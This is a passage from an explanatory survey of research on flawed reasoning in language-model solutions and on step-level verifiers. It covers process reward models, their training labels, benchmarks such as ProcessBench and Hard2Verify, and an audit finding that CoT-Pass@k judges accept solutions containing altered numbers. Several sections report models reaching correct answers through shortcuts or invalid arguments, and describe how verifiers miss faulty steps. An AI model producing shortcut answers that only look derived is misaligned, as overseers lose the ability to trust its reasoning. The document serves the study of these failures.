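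That may not hold for every model. If a model rarely takes shortcuts, the panel has few to miss and many clean solutions to flag by mistake. The labelled sample also contained extra solutions that an earlier automatic judge had flagged. When the researchers corrected that judge's results for the sampling, the estimated rate rose in every subject. This supports their view, but the correction covered right and wrong answers together.

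The experts' labels are uncertain too. Only one expert labeled each solution, so agreement between experts could not be measured, and the experts considered some cases borderline. They also found that about 3% of the questions had wrong reference answers or were impossible to solve.

Ren and colleagues told the three panel models to answer the same questions without shortcuts, and to abstain if they could not derive an answer. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models abstained on 22.5% of questions. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell from 34.7% to 31.3%. So a little under 60% of the lost accuracy came from answers that had relied on shortcuts, and the rest came from sound solutions. There was little sign that the models could replace their shortcuts with proper derivations on the hardest questions, although on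 competition mathematics one version of the instructions raised the share of sound correct answers from 51.9% to 56.2%.

### A shortcut can be a valid argument

The search for six primes counts as a hack, but it proves its answer. Every whole number above 1 has only one factorisation into primes, so if the six numbers are prime and have the right product, no other set of primes can be correct. Ren and colleagues object that the search replaces the number theory the question was supposed to test. The thallium solution's one check fits the remembered answer but does not rule out the alternatives, so the written argument does not establish the conclusion.

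A rate of "hacked" answers therefore includes both invalid arguments and valid ones that avoid the intended method. An examiner testing a student's grasp of number theory has reason to reject both kinds, but someone who only needs the six primes can accept the search.

A solution can also use the intended method but make a mistake along the way. Ren and colleagues ran a step-by-step error checker on 226 solutions with correct answers. It flagged 85.3% of the hacked solutions, but also 53.0% of the clean ones. The two kinds of fault overlap, but not closely enough to estimate how common one is by counting the other.

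### An omitted step is not always a false one

For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues recruited 13 judges with experience of elite mathematics competitions and gave them guidelines on how much a proof could reasonably leave for the reader to fill in. When two judges graded the same proof, they agreed on whether it was correct 90.4% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar accuracy on problems with a definite final answer, but requiring a correct proof as well reduced Gemini's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

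Graders find it harder to agree on research-level mathematics. In *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians scored solutions from 0 to 3. In a small test, different graders gave the same score in 56.2% of cases. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 75% on questions with final answers and produced complete solutions to an estimated 49% of the main problems. The 26-point gap is not a rate of wrong reasoning, because the two sets of questions differ and a solution can be incomplete without containing a false step. When models went wrong, they often made a single unjustified assumption that simplified the problem, and sometimes called it a "well-known result".

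A computer can check the same proofs against strict and lenient standards, so we can measure how much the choice of standard affects the results. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) asked 24 models to prove 400 statements of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". The models wrote their proofs in a small formal language that the prompt explained in full. Every statement was provable, so the test measured only the quality of the proofs.

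The strict checker rejected any departure from the rules. The lenient one corrected punctuation and allowed minor misuses of a rule, but still rejected conclusions that did not follow. In one proof, DeepSeek-R1 derived C from "A and C" by citing the rule that extracts the left half of such a statement. C is the right half, so the citation is wrong, but C does follow.

Lenient marking raised scores by an average of 19 percentage points, with increases ranging from 5 to 39. GPT-5.2's score rose from 84% to 98%, and DeepSeek-R1-0528's from 21% to 60%. Models with middling scores gained the most, because they often had a workable plan but made small errors in writing it down. The weakest models gained less because they rarely found a plan, and the best because they made few such errors.

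Arkoudas and Batzoglou see merit in both strict and lenient marking. Strict marking understates the models' logical ability, because they had almost no previous exposure to this language and even a brilliant logician would make mistakes at first. On the other hand, the language is simple, the prompt included examples, and following stated rules is arguably part of reasoning. Neither score is wrong, but only the lenient one comes close to measuring how often the inferences themselves are valid.

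### Right verdict, wrong diagnosis

A model can correctly judge that something is faulty but misidentify the fault. Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Solver to System*, tested this with 32 programs that simulate physical processes such as heat flow and waves. They made a faulty version of each by adding small defects, such as a reversed sign, that corrupt the physics but still let the program run. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash read the programs and could then take up to six actions to run, modify or analyse them before giving a verdict.

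The researchers collected 488 cases in which a model had correctly called a faulty program invalid. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared each explanation with the original and faulty code. Even when Gemini 2.5 Flash used extended thinking, its explanations named none of the real defects in 31% of its correct verdicts and made a false claim about the code in 21%. Gemini 3.7 Flash always named at least one real defect, and made false claims in 3.2% to 4.9% of cases, depending on how much thinking it was allowed.

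In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash, this time without extended thinking, noticed that a fluid simulation had broken down and produced values that were not numbers. It blamed the calculation of a shock wave's speed, but that calculation was correct, and the real defect was a subtraction in the wrong order. This explanation made a false claim about the code, but the percentages for Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended thinking imply that at least 10% of its correct verdicts missed the defect without making one. An explanation can miss the defect this way if it describes the symptoms accurately and leaves out the cause.

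A human expert reviewed 20 of the explanations without seeing the judge model's assessments. The expert and the judge agreed in 19 cases on whether the explanation named a real defect, and in 18 on whether it made a false claim. In both disagreements about false claims, the judge found one by Gemini 2.5 Flash and the expert did not, so the 21% figure may be slightly too high.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou observed a similar gap when models checked 300 formal proofs, half of them faulty. GPT-4o gave the right verdict on 51%, about the same as chance, but scored only 23% when it also had to identify the first error in each faulty proof. The same requirement lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score only from 97% to 94%.

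### How the counting rule changes the rate

The highest figure, 69%, comes from Advani's study of three small models released in 2023 and 2024. Judge models gave each step 1 point if it was correct, 0.5 if it was partly flawed and 0 if it was wrong. Advani classified a chain as flawed if its average score was below 0.8. By that rule, 50.2% to 69.3% of correct answers had flawed reasoning, depending on the model.

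Averaging the step scores can hide a serious error in a long chain. A ten-step chain with one completely wrong step scores 0.9 and passes, even if the conclusion depends on that step, while a two-step chain with one partial flaw scores 0.75 and counts as flawed.

The measured rate of flawed reasoning also depends on how serious a defect must be to count. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models examined nemotron-3-super's solutions to a 2026 mathematics competition. Solutions with correct answers contained an average of 0.99 defects, of which the panel considered 0.17 fatal. At most 17% of these solutions therefore had a fatal defect, while the share with any defect could be far higher. The choice of pass mark has a similar effect. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) used a benchmark that scores proofs from 0 to 7, and accepting a 6 as correct changed the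 measured accuracy of most of the verifiers.

Some percentages are also easy to misread. In *GRACE*, 49.5% of the chains with at least one step that departed from the supplied passages still reached the correct answer. Some of these models had relied on remembered facts and others had later corrected themselves, which raises the question of whether a corrected error should count. The 49.5% is the share of faulty chains that reached correct answers, and the share of correct answers that came from faulty chains can be much lower. Suppose that 10 chains in 100 are faulty, and that 5 of those and 85 of the 90 sound chains reach the right answer. Half of the faulty chains then succeed, but fewer than 6% of the correct answers come from a faulty chain.

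## How do step-level verifiers work?

Experts can find the faulty step in a solution, but paying them to read everything a language model writes would cost too much, so developers train or prompt other models to check the steps. A common trained checker is the process reward model, which reads a problem and a partial solution and scores the latest step between 0 and 1. The meaning of the score depends on the training labels, which may record whether a person considered the step correct or how often solutions containing it go on to reach the right answer.

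### Learning from human labels

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, built a large set of human labels called PRM800K. They trained a version of GPT-4 to write each step on a new line, so that a program could split a solution at the line breaks. People who knew the right answer then read the steps in order and labelled each one:

- *positive* if the step was correct, reasonable and made progress
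- *neutral* if it was correct and reasonable but made no progress
- *negative* otherwise

PRM800K has about 800,000 labels for 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. In the main phase of the project, labellers stopped at the first step they marked negative.

Only 14.2% of the solutions in the dataset reach the correct answer, because Lightman and colleagues chose wrong solutions that their current process reward model rated highly. They did this because the model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In a simulation, this selection made the labels about 2.6 times as useful as labels for randomly chosen solutions. But it left the dataset with relatively few examples of an invalid step in a solution that ends correctly.

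Lightman and colleagues accepted only labellers who agreed with them on at least 75% of a set of trial questions. They kept testing labellers afterwards and removed those whose work got worse. The 75% threshold doesn't measure the error rate of the finished dataset, so it doesn't support the inference in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) that up to 25% of the labels may be wrong.

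During training, the process reward model reads a solution and predicts a label after each step. With two labels, training usually minimises this quantity, called the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −Σ [yₜ log rₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − rₜ)]

Here yₜ is 1 if the label for step t is "correct" and 0 if it is "incorrect", and rₜ is the model's score. If a step is correct, a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and a score of 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes add the most.

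To test the process reward model, Lightman and colleagues generated many solutions to each problem and used the model to select one. On questions from recent mathematics and science exams, with 100 solutions per question, the selected answer was correct 72.9% of the time. Accuracy was 63.8% when they selected with a model trained only on whether final answers were right, and 61.3% when they took the most common answer.

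The process reward model still missed some plausible mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The process reward model accepted a solution that counted five favourable outcomes out of 30, one for each colour. The correct count is ten, because Bob has two balls of the colour that Alice gave him and can return either.

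### Combining the step scores

Choosing between solutions requires one number for each. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Another common rule takes the lowest step score. The two rules can disagree:

| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product |
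|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.41 |

B ranks higher by minimum score because A has the most doubtful step, but A ranks higher by product because B's several moderate doubts lower the product more than A's one large doubt does. The product also falls with length, so thirty steps that score 0.98 each have a lower product (0.55) than five steps that score 0.90 each (0.59).

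Lightman and colleagues found little difference between multiplying the step scores and taking the minimum. With 1,860 solutions per problem, selecting by product gave a correct answer for 78.2% of problems, and selecting by minimum did so for 77.6%. Many later process reward models average the scores instead, which can hide one bad step in a long solution, as in Advani's study. None of these rules is needed to locate the first error, which is simply the first step whose score falls below a threshold.

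### Labels that measure promise

Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, developed an automatic substitute. They cut a solution off after a given step, had a language model finish it eight times, and compared the eight final answers with the known correct one. This gives two possible labels:

- soft label = (continuations that reach the correct answer) / 8
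- hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer, and 0 otherwise

Suppose that Nina buys four packs of six pens and gives away five pens, and the question is how many she has left. The answer is 19. The results for a correct and an incorrect first step might look like this:

| First step | Continuations that reach 19 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 6 = 24 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
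| 4 × 6 = 26 | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 |

In the second row, two continuations correct the mistake. The soft label is low, as it should be, but the hard label marks the wrong step as correct. The opposite error occurs on difficult problems, where a correct step may be labeled 0 because the model fails to finish the solution.

Wang and colleagues trained their process reward model on hard labels, which they defined as measuring a step's "potential to deduce the correct answer". When the model selected from 256 solutions that a LLaMA2-70B model wrote for each grade-school problem, 93.2% of its choices were correct, compared with 91.8% for a model trained on final answers and 88.0% for choosing the most common answer.

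A step's potential to lead to the correct answer is different from its validity. Suppose a chain of thought about whether helium is a noble gas contains the earlier invalid argument that it must be one because it is colourless. A model that already knows the answer will end all eight continuations with "yes", so the invalid step gets a perfect score, with a soft label of 8/8 and a hard label of 1. Arguing that helium is a noble gas because it is lighter than air would get the same score, and the model would also answer correctly eight times out of eight with no argument at all.

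If nitrogen replaces helium, the inference is equally bad, but the label is likely to be lower because any continuation that accepts the step will give the wrong answer. Like source checking, continuation-based labels can therefore penalise an invalid inference only when its conclusion is false.

Comparing the success rates before and after a step does not solve this problem, since both are 100% for helium. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to train a process reward model for software testing. Human reviewers corrected 46 of the 450 step labels they checked, or about 10%.

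The error rate can be much higher in mathematics. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, used seven models to produce hard labels for steps that people had already labelled in PRM800K. The automatic labels matched the human ones only 61% to 67% of the time. Larger models did not produce better labels. A general model with 32 billion parameters matched 63.1%, and a mathematics model with 1.5 billion matched 66.5%. A stronger model can reach the right answer from more of the solutions that begin correctly, but also from more of those that contain an error.

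### Correcting the labels

Xie and colleagues tried to remove the errors in two stages. A judge model reads each continuation that reaches the right answer and looks for a later passage that explicitly corrects the step under test. If it finds one, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. In the pens example, both successful continuations from "4 × 6 = 26" would count as failures, and the hard label would become 0.

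The next stage corrects labels during training. Xie and colleagues train a process reward model, use it to score the training steps again, and compare each score r with the current label y. If they differ by more than a threshold δ, the score replaces the label:

new y = r if |r − y| > δ, and y otherwise

They then train the model again and repeat the process. On ProcessBench, the average F1 rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 with the judge's corrections and 57.4 with both stages.

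The judge's corrections would not help with the argument about helium, because its conclusion is true and a continuation can reach the right answer without revising anything. The second stage might correct the label, but only if the model has learned from other examples to give such inferences a low score.

### Learning which step to blame

Another approach learns from final answers instead of step labels. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, assume that a solution is wrong if and only if at least one of its steps is wrong. Their model estimates, after each step t, the probability pₜ that the solution so far contains an error. Training combines these estimates into one prediction for the whole solution and compares it with whether the final answer was wrong.

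The obvious way to combine them is to take the largest estimate. When Jia and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make a meaningful prediction only after the final step, by which point it had the whole solution and didn't need to find the error. They therefore used a weighted average that favours high estimates but gives every step some influence:

prediction = Σ wₜpₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/T) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/T)

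T controls how much extra weight the average gives to high estimates. For a two-step solution with estimates of 0.1 and 0.9, setting T to 0.5 gives weights of about 0.17 and 0.83 and a prediction of 0.77, compared with an ordinary average of 0.5. Jia and colleagues report that their method located errors better than the leading earlier methods that learn only from final answers.

They also prove that minimising the average loss recovers the true labels if T is small enough and the data meet mild conditions. But the proof assumes that a chain is labelled "wrong" whenever it contains an error, whereas their training data labels a chain by its final answer. The invalid argument about helium would therefore be labelled as having no errors. Similar arguments with false conclusions, such as the one about nitrogen, would train the model to find an error, so the result would depend on how many of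 each kind the data contained.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* combines a small number of human step labels with a larger number of final answers. It allows for the possibility that a solution goes wrong and then recovers. For each step, the model estimates a *break* probability bₜ, that the step introduces an error into sound reasoning, and a *repair* probability cₜ, that it fixes an earlier error. If vₜ is the probability that the reasoning contains no unresolved error after step t, then

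vₜ = vₜ₋₁(1 − bₜ) + (1 − vₜ₋₁)cₜ

Suppose v is 0.9 before a doubtful step with a break probability of 0.8 and a repair probability of 0.1. After the step, v falls to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.19. If the next step corrects the mistake, with a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.9, v rises to 0.91. Human labels train the intermediate values, and the final answer trains the last one.

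The model used only 20% of PRM800K for its step labels. Compared with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, an established process reward model, it improved results by an average of 5.6% when guiding a search through possible next steps and 2.1% when supplying the reward for training another model. The final value of v can be high even if an earlier step is invalid, so finding every error also requires checking the break probabilities.

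### Labels from a model's own judgement

A judge model can also label steps directly. *PRO-Step* (2026) used QwQ-32B to label the steps of systems that search for information before answering. Its labels matched the research team's on 84% of steps in a sample of 50 solutions. A stronger model also audited the labels. Its agreement with QwQ-32B, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning. The reasoning steps made up just 10% of the audit, and the judge had to decide whether they added new and useful information, which is more subjective than deciding whether an inference is valid.

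Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, avoid both human labels and known answers. They place a plus or minus sign after each step of a solution and measure how probable a language model finds those signs. To test the hypothesis that the first error is at step j, they put a plus after every earlier step and a minus after step j, then add the logarithms of the probabilities:

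score(j) = log P(minus after step j) + Σ log P(plus after step t), for all t before j

Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 to a plus sign after three successive steps. The probability that the first error is at step 2 is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the probability that there is no error is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 ≈ 0.16. Step 2 is therefore the most likely location of the first error.

The method scores several solutions together, so that the earlier ones and their proposed labels serve as examples for the later ones. At first, the model gave high scores to any set of labels that all gave the same location, regardless of where the real errors were, so Gadetsky and colleagues added a correction. They then trained a process reward model to find the locations with the highest joint scores. On ProcessBench, the trained model was up to 15 percentage points more accurate at locating the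 first error than the same base model judging each solution separately.

The training signal comes entirely from what the base model rates as plausible. Unlike Math-Shepherd's, it does not reward a step for leading to the right answer, but it may repeat the base model's mistakes. A model that has learned that helium is a noble gas might put a plus sign after the invalid argument for that reason alone.

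### Labels from planning problems

Pisano and Navigli get more precise labels by using problems whose rules a computer can apply exactly. Their problems include sliding-tile puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi and the delivery of packages. Each step is an action, and a planning program, which searches for the shortest series of actions that reaches the goal, determines its reward:

| Type of action | Reward |
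|---|---|
| The rules do not allow it | 0 |
| Allowed, but makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
| Allowed, but the best plan must then return to an earlier position | 0.5 |
| Allowed, but not part of any best plan | 0.75 |
| Part of a best plan | 1 |

In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, putting a large disc on a smaller one is labelled 0. The program samples several actions from each position, labels them, puts them into ordinary language, then makes the best move and repeats. This produced 984,974 labelled steps from 14,714 problems in eleven families. Adding these steps to PRM800K and Math-Shepherd's data improved process reward models on mathematical reasoning and, especially, on other kinds.

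These labels do not depend on anyone's opinion or on what a model remembers, and neither do the labels that a proof checker assigns to steps in *LeanPRM* (2026). But the scale combines validity with usefulness. The bottom category contains the illegal moves, and the other four rank legal moves by how much they help, so a score of 0.25 means that a step is legal but disastrous for the plan. A chain of thought in ordinary language also has no complete list of legal moves, and the process reward model has to generalise from puzzles that have one.

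### Writing a critique before the verdict

The process reward models described so far return a score with no explanation. A *generative* verifier writes an analysis of the step before giving a verdict. According to Xie and colleagues, such verifiers generalise better and can benefit from more computation when they run. A person can also read the analysis to see which error the verifier reports.

However, the critique is itself a chain of thought and may not describe a check that took place. In *Graph of Verification* (2026), Fang, Zhang and colleagues asked models to check long lists of additions one equation at a time. The models wrote what looked like a check of every equation but still missed errors.

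GPT-3.5, an older model, had even more trouble with complete solutions. In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Ling, Fang and colleagues asked it to reason about whether solutions to six kinds of problem were correct. Even with two worked examples in the prompt, it recognised 97% of the valid solutions but only 7% of the faulty ones. The researchers suspected that too much irrelevant material was distracting it.

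### Showing the verifier only the premises

Ling and colleagues designed a format called Natural Program that makes premises explicit. The model numbers the facts in the question and continues the numbering through its solution, citing the statements each step depends on. The verifier then receives only the step and the cited statements, analyses them, and answers yes or no.

With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-3.5's average accuracy was 57% when it saw all the earlier statements and 69% when it saw only the cited ones. Without the worked example, accuracy with only the cited statements fell to 53%. The method caught only 6% of the faulty solutions on a task that involved joining the last letters of several words. Each step in that task depends on all the earlier ones, so there is little to leave out.

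A wrong citation can make the verifier reject a correct step. In an example from Ling and colleagues, 0.81 inches of rain fell in March and 0.35 inches less fell in April. The model correctly calculated 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46 but cited only the statement about the difference, so the verifier did not have the March figure and rejected the step. Ling and colleagues count this as a success because the stated justification was incomplete, though it would be a false alarm to someone who wants to know whether the reasoning works.

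In strict logic, a missing premise could make a perfect verifier reject a valid step but never accept an invalid one, because a conclusion that follows from some of the premises also follows from all of them. Real verifiers, however, also fill gaps with their own assumptions. Suppose a problem specifies that x is negative, and a later step replaces √(x²) with x. If the step does not cite that premise, a verifier may assume that x is positive and accept the error. Natural Program even allows some unstated premises, such as November having 30 days. Similarly, a verifier given only the premises about colour could still use background knowledge to accept that helium is a noble gas.

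Graph of Verification extends the idea to a network of dependencies. Each statement is a point in the network, and arrows lead to it from the statements it depends on. The verifier checks premises before conclusions and stops at the first statement that fails. The network cannot contain loops, which rules out circular arguments.

Fang and colleagues tested this on triangles of numbers. The top row contains up to eight four-digit numbers, and each number below it is the sum of the two neighbours above, down to a single number. The researchers changed one digit in about half of the triangles. On triangles with eight starting numbers, which require 28 additions, Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 of 49.5 when it checked all the additions together and 98.1 when it checked each one separately and was given only the two numbers involved. With two starting numbers, and therefore one addition, separate checking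 gave no advantage.

Here the dependencies are known exactly. Ordinary prose rarely identifies its premises, so a model has to infer them, which Fang and colleagues consider too unreliable. They therefore check prose one paragraph at a time, giving the verifier all the earlier paragraphs as context. On the competition problems in one part of ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-32B had an F1 of 49.4 when given the whole solution at once, 66.5 with PARC, a method that extracts the premises of each step, and 72.7 with the paragraph method. The comparison with PARC is imperfect because the methods differ in the size of the units they check as well as in the context they provide, and because Fang and colleagues took PARC's results from another team.

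Checking smaller pieces can also make a verifier too strict. When Llama-3.3-70B checked solutions to olympiad problems paragraph by paragraph, it located 57.0% of errors, up from 30.9%, but accepted 64.6% of error-free solutions, down from 90.0%.

### The costs of accepting and rejecting wrongly

Balcan and colleagues developed a theory of how a verifier can learn to balance these two kinds of mistake. The learner starts with n candidate verifiers. The theory assumes that one of them always agrees with an expert, and that the expert can judge each step from the problem and the earlier steps alone. The learner sees one solution at a time, predicts where the first error is, and then finds out the expert's answer. The theory makes no assumption about how the solutions are chosen, which is useful because a generator may change what it writes in response to the verifier.

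If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the learner can follow the majority of the remaining candidates. Every mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so a learner that starts with n candidates makes at most log₂ n mistakes, or 10 for 1,024 candidates.

A learner that must never accept a faulty step has to reject a step whenever any remaining candidate rejects it. A mistaken rejection may eliminate only that candidate, so the learner can make up to n − 1 mistakes, or 1,023 in this example. This worst case occurs when each candidate rejects a different solution and accepts all the others. If the learner were allowed to wrongly accept one solution, it could accept everything until the expert pointed out the bad one, which would identify the correct candidate after one mistake.

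More generally, if the learner may wrongly accept up to k times, Balcan and colleagues show that it can keep its total number of mistakes to the largest m for which

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k + 1) ≤ n

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m. For 1,024 candidates, this gives:

| Wrong acceptances allowed | Maximum mistakes of both kinds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 44 |
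| 2 | 18 |
| 9 | 10 |

Allowing even one wrong acceptance can therefore prevent a very large number of wrong rejections.

The two kinds of mistake have different consequences when the verifier guides a model as it writes. If a model has a 50% chance of writing each step correctly, its chance of writing ten correct steps in a row is less than 0.1%. A perfect verifier that lets the model try each step up to ten times raises that chance to about 99%. An imperfect verifier may let a faulty step into the solution, or reject correct steps until the attempts run out and the system replies "I don't know".

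Balcan and colleagues prove limits for both outcomes. Let εₛ and ε_c be error rates that depend on how many wrong acceptances and wrong rejections the learner can make. Let γ be the share of problems on which the model always has a reasonable chance of writing a correct next step, and δ a small allowance for bad luck. Then

P(wrong solution) ≤ εₛ

P("I don't know") ≤ (1 − γ) + ε_c + εₛ + δ

The first limit does not depend on wrong rejections, so a verifier that never accepts a faulty step would produce no wrong solutions, no matter how often it gave up. These guarantees require accurate feedback from the expert, so they do not cover a process reward model trained on continuation-based labels, which in Xie and colleagues' tests disagreed with people at least about a third of the time.

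Wrongly rejecting a correct step can also lead a verifier to accept a faulty one, depending on how it was trained. Balcan and colleagues construct a case in which, after the verifier rejects a correct step, the model often proposes a particular faulty step that it would otherwise almost never write. A verifier trained only on a perfect verifier's decisions would never have seen this happen, because a perfect verifier does not reject correct steps, so it would not have learned to recognise the faulty step. A verifier trained on the results of its own decisions does encounter the step and learns from the expert's feedback to reject it.

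## How well do models and people find faulty steps?

Finding a faulty step is harder than noticing that a solution contains a mistake. Both models and people are more likely to miss a fault when the final answer is correct, and their measured accuracy depends heavily on the kind of fault, the length of the reasoning and the rules for counting errors.

### ProcessBench and Hard2Verify

Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench from solutions that twelve language models wrote in 2024. The problems range from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics, and about nine in ten have a single final answer. Human experts marked the earliest error in each solution and did not label the steps after it.

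*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses harder problems and more capable models than earlier tests did. It contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from ten recent olympiads. Most of the problems ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. Annotators, most of whom had advanced degrees in mathematics, labelled all 1,860 steps with the official solutions for reference, and other experts reviewed the labels three times. They judged 1,080 steps correct and 780 incorrect, and the work took more than 500 hours.

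The benchmarks differ in how they treat a valid step that continues from an earlier mistake, such as cos(−28°) = cos 28° in the cosine problem. ProcessBench doesn't label such steps. Hard2Verify marks them incorrect, as a strict olympiad examiner would, along with steps that rely on a result without justifying it. The 780 steps marked incorrect therefore include an unknown number of valid inferences. A verifier that checked only whether each step follows from the previous ones would accept some of these steps and score lower. This problem doesn't arise when the task is to identify the first error.

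Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers on three tasks: labelling every step, deciding whether the whole solution is correct, and naming the first error. They scored each task with the same harmonic mean that ProcessBench calls F1. These are the results for six of them:

| Verifier | Every step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
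| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.7 | 33.6 | 21.3 |

GPT-5 did best on all three tasks, although some of the solutions that it, Gemini and Claude judged were their own. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, did not do well on the harder proofs, even though it had scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, an older benchmark.

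The table also shows how poorly a weaker model can check a stronger one's reasoning. Pandit and colleagues found that weak verifiers marked nearly every step as correct. GPT-4.1's accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on incorrect steps averaged 56.2%. Together with its F1 of 24.7, this implies that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 14% of the incorrect ones.

These scores date from October 2025 and do not show what a current verifier can do, because the best models of late 2026 are far stronger at mathematics. A newer result on ProcessBench also comes from an older model. In September 2026, Wang, Yang and colleagues reported in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that DeepSeek-V3.2 located 80.7% of errors in the benchmark's grade-school solutions and passed 95.3% of the error-free solutions, which gives an F1 of 87.4.

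### An audit of judges that approve reasoning

Some researchers already use judge models to decide whether a correct answer deserves credit. A common measure of a model's ability, called Pass@k, estimates how likely it is that at least one of k attempts at a question reaches the right answer. If c of n sampled solutions are correct, then

Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b things from a. A lucky guess counts as much as a sound derivation. Wen and colleagues therefore proposed CoT-Pass@k, which uses the same formula but counts a correct solution towards c only if a judge model approves its reasoning. Suppose that two of four solutions are correct. Pass@2 is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. If the judge rejects the reasoning in one of the two, CoT-Pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5.

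The new measure is useful only if the judge notices bad reasoning. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested this in September 2026 with 720 correct solutions to competition and school-exam problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. Two small reasoning models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, had written them. A program made four altered copies of each solution:

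- **Wrong number in the middle.** It changed one number between 40% and 70% of the way through, choosing a number that appears in neither the question nor the answer.
- **Truncation.** It deleted the last quarter of the reasoning and put the correct answer back at the end.
- **Wrong final answer.** It changed only the final answer.
- **Consistent wrong answer.** It replaced the correct answer with the same wrong number everywhere it appeared in the chain.

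Every wrong number was close to the original, for example with two digits swapped. No language model made the changes, so the researchers knew exactly what each change was.

Three judge models gave three verdicts on each version, and the majority decided. They used the metric's original prompt, which tells the judge to analyse the solution step by step and to look for calculation errors even if the final answer is correct. (For Turkish and Portuguese problems, the researchers added a short note about language.) R1-distill, a model with 8 billion parameters, is the judge that Wen and colleagues used. The table gives the percentage of solutions that each judge accepted:

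| Version of the solution | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93 | 98 | 90 |
| Wrong number in the middle | 93 | 98 | 92 |
| Truncation | 85 | 92 | 87 |
| Wrong final answer | 18 | 34 | 71 |
| Consistent wrong answer | 25 | 54 | 62 |

Changing a number in the middle of the reasoning had no detectable effect on any judge. Deleting a quarter of the reasoning lowered acceptance by only 3 to 8 points, and some of that drop may be due to the visible gap the deletion left rather than the missing reasoning itself. Changing the final answer lowered acceptance by 75 points for V4-Flash and 64 for Qwen3.6.

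The last two rows isolate the effect of agreement between the chain and the answer. Both versions end with the same wrong answer, but the consistent one also has the wrong number throughout its reasoning. A judge that checked the mathematics should reject the consistent version at least as often as the other. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 instead accepted it more often, by about 7 and 20 points, so they must have given some credit for consistency.

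However, the models cannot have checked only for consistency. V4-Flash still rejected three-quarters of the consistent wrong answers, where the chain and the answer agreed. It may have found a step that no longer worked, or solved the problem itself and compared the results. The size of the change also mattered. Qwen3.6 accepted 71% of the consistent wrong answers that were within 1% of the correct value, but only 26% of those more than double it.

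R1-distill, by contrast, accepted the consistent version less often than the plain one, though it accepted most wrong answers of both kinds. When it judged the same unaltered solution three times, its verdicts disagreed 22% of the time. Taşaltı and colleagues mention a related finding by Tu and colleagues (2026) that weaker judges accept wrong answers more readily when a fluent chain of reasoning accompanies them.

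### Is one altered number a fair test?

A lenient reader could treat the altered number as a typo. If a solution states that 4 × 6 = 26 but then subtracts 5 from 24, the first step is wrong, but the rest of the argument does not depend on it. The program changed a number in only one place, and the researchers did not check by hand whether later steps used it. Some changes may therefore have affected only an unimportant side calculation.

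The chains were also long. On four of the five problem sets, the typical solution had between 12,000 and 24,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. One wrong digit is easy to miss in a text that long, but length does not fully explain the result, because the judges did no better on the Portuguese exams, where the typical solution had 3,700 tokens. The prompt also told them to look for exactly this kind of mistake.

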